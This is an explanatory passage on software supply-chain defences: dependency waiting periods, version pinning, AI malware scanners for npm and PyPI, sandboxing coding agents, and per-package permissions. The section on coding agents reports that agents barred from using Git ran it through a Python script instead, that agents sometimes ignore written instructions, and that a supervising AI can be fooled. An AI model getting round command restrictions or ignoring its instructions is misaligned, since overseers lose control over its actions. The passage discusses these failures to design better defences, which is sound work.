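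Until recently there was little danger that every project would wait before updating. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. By the end of April 2026, only 135 had ever adopted a waiting period, usually of seven days. pnpm introduced a one-day wait by default in late April and Dependabot a three-day one in July, so many projects now wait without having decided to. However, pnpm's default allows a newer release if no older one fits.

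Attackers can also outlast a waiting period. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* points out that a delay does little against malicious code that hasn't been removed when the delay ends. Unit 42 reports attacks that use dormant dependencies, which become active only under certain conditions, and the eight npm packages that Arghire described had been spreading malware since 2023. Sonatype has a commercial interest here because it sells tools for screening packages, but a waiting period does not itself distinguish bad releases from good ones.

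For the same reason, a waiting period can delay urgent fixes, and most exploitation of newly disclosed flaws starts within a week. In the earlier example, a project with 1,000 dependencies that updates every day has a risk of about 0.7% a year of installing a malicious version, and a wait can remove at most that risk. If the wait also delays five urgent fixes a year, it does more harm than good once each delay adds more than a 0.14% chance of a successful attack. For a build server that always fetches the newest versions, with a risk of nearly 9.5%, the threshold is almost 2% per fix. Exempting security fixes from the wait, as Dependabot does, avoids most of this harm, but fixes that maintainers release without identifying them as security fixes are still delayed.

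Pinning exact versions in a lockfile keeps a project from installing a malicious release automatically, but it doesn't help when someone updates, or in tests that build a fresh project, as at Backstage. Pinned versions also accumulate known flaws as they age. Build plugins need pinning too. SLSA advises identifying each one by a fingerprint of its contents, since an attacker who controls the plugin can move a version label to different code.

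### AI scanning of new packages

Guo and colleagues compared 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious npm packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones. IntelGuard, which uses a language model, did best, scoring 96% on a measure that penalizes both missed malware and false alarms. GuardDog, a conventional tool that follows how data moves through the code, scored 93%. Some of the other tools missed more than half the malware, and for some, half the alarms were false.

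IntelGuard caught 49 percentage points more of the malware than another tool that used the same model. The other tool gave the model only the code to judge. IntelGuard first looks up similar cases in a collection of more than 8,000 security reports, then checks whether the package's behaviour fits its stated purpose. This check addresses the problem of intent directly, since sending files to a server is normal for a backup tool but suspicious in a package that formats dates. IntelGuard's advantage may be smaller on new attacks, because some of the reports in its collection may cover the same malware as the test.

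Tests of this kind also make false alarms look less serious than they are, because nearly half the packages in the test were malicious. On a real registry about one new package in a thousand is. A tool that catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless packages would be right in about 94% of its alarms on Guo and colleagues' test. PyPI handles roughly 2,500 packages a day, of which perhaps two or three are malicious, so the same tool would raise about 125 false alarms a day and be right about 2% of the time. (Popular packages trigger more false alarms than ordinary ones, so the real result might be somewhat better.)

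*One Detector Fits All* (2025) ran a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, tuned to flag only about one in a thousand harmless packages. On average, it found 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms a day, few enough for one person to check in a morning. A trial like this can't measure how much malware the detector missed. PyGuard, the detector in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, takes an average of 34 seconds per package, so one copy could just about keep up with 2,500 packages a day, roughly the volume in the first trial. It found 219 malicious packages that PyPI's staff confirmed and removed, but people had already downloaded them about 39,000 times.

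AI scanning has also helped catch a major attack, the TanStack compromise. Kurmi (2026) of StepSecurity reports that the company's AI package scanner detected it. TanStack credits Kurmi with the discovery in its summary and another researcher with the first full public report in its timeline.

Scanning would help more if registries did it before releasing a package, because they could then catch malware before anyone installed it. Attackers made no attempt to hide 80% of the malware that Guo and colleagues studied, which the researchers blame on npm's lack of such a check. If a check became mandatory, more attackers would hide their code, and they could test it against public scanners before uploading it. Memory errors don't change in response to the compiler, so a compiler's guarantee lasts, whereas a detector loses accuracy as attackers adapt. The detection rate of one of the older machine-learning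 tools in the comparison fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023, though this was because malware had become simpler and looked more like ordinary code.

### What coding agents may install and reach

Bloom estimates that agents on a developer's machine install close to 350 packages a month, or about 16 per working day, not counting those packages' own dependencies. The estimate is based on a few dozen organisations and comes from a company that sells security products, but even a third as many packages would be too many to check by hand.

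*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) explains why the obvious controls on AI coding agents fail. If a person has to approve every command, the agent loses most of its usefulness, and most people eventually click "allow all". Lists of forbidden commands fail because there is usually another way to do the same thing. The paper cites reports of agents that weren't allowed to use the version-control program Git and used it through a Python script instead. Agents sometimes ignore written instructions, and a second AI that supervises the first can be fooled by the same tricks.

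One proposal is to let the agent do what it likes inside an isolated environment called Terok, which treats the agent and everything it produces as untrusted. The agent works in a container, a closed-off part of the system with its own files. The developer's personal files and credentials stay outside, including the key to the paid AI service, which the March attack on LiteLLM tried to steal. Docker Sandboxes, NVIDIA's OpenShell and other products work similarly. Terok's protection depends on nothing being able to break out of the container, and its designers still want a person to review the resulting code.

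Keeping credentials out of an agent's sandbox is probably more important than blocking its network access. An agent needs to download packages and often needs GitHub, and the Mini Shai-Hulud worms sent stolen data to new public repositories on GitHub, so a sandbox that allows GitHub would have let that traffic through. But a worm that finds no credentials has nothing worth sending. The sandbox doesn't protect other machines if the agent adds a malicious package to the project and a person merges the change, because the package then goes to the build server and perhaps to customers.

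Waiting periods and script limits apply to agents too, if the agents can't change the settings. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) relays a request that every package manager accept a single computer-wide setting for the minimum age of a release. Such a setting would cover an agent whichever package manager it used.

### Permissions for packages

Even if malice can't be prevented, supporters of sandboxing make a good case that its effects can be limited. Rust doesn't stop programmers from making mistakes either, but it confines dangerous operations to code marked unsafe. A package system could similarly deny a package access to files and the network until the project grants it. insanitybit (2025) argues in *On dependency cooldowns* that the underlying problems are stolen credentials and package managers with too many privileges, and that both have had solutions for decades.

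Limiting permissions would work very well for many packages. Chalk, which attackers hijacked in September 2025, colours text in a terminal and needs neither files nor the network. If it had no permissions, an attacker who took it over couldn't read a password file or send it anywhere. A worm would have to take over one of the packages that need both, and reviewers could concentrate on those.

Permissions limit what a package can do, but they don't remove malicious code the way a compiler's checks remove memory errors. A library for connecting to a cloud service has to read credentials and contact servers, so malicious code inside it could steal the credentials using only the access the library needs. Other attacks need no access at all. For example, a hijacked library that checks passwords could accept the attacker's password.

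Enforcing per-package permissions is also difficult, because packages in one program normally share memory. A package without network access could alter an object belonging to a package with access, and make that package send data. The language has to keep packages apart, which it can do only if no package can write to memory it shouldn't. The permissions therefore depend on memory safety, and a single component written in C could get around them.

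No large registry appears to enforce permissions for each package while a program runs. npm 12 enforces them only during installation, and Rust's package manager still runs build scripts without requiring approval. Deno, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, blocks access to files and the network by default, but each permission applies to the whole program, including all its packages, just as phone permissions apply to a whole app. LavaMoat, from the developers of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, gives each JavaScript package its own limits, but projects must opt in.

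Java went furthest, with a Security Manager that could grant different permissions to different libraries. Few programs used it, partly because somebody had to write and maintain long lists of the permissions each library needed. Java's developers marked it for removal in 2021 and disabled it in 2025. AI could make the lists much easier to write, since an agent can read a package's code and draft one. People would still have to decide what to do when an update needs more access than the last version did, and a hijacked release would often look like such an update.
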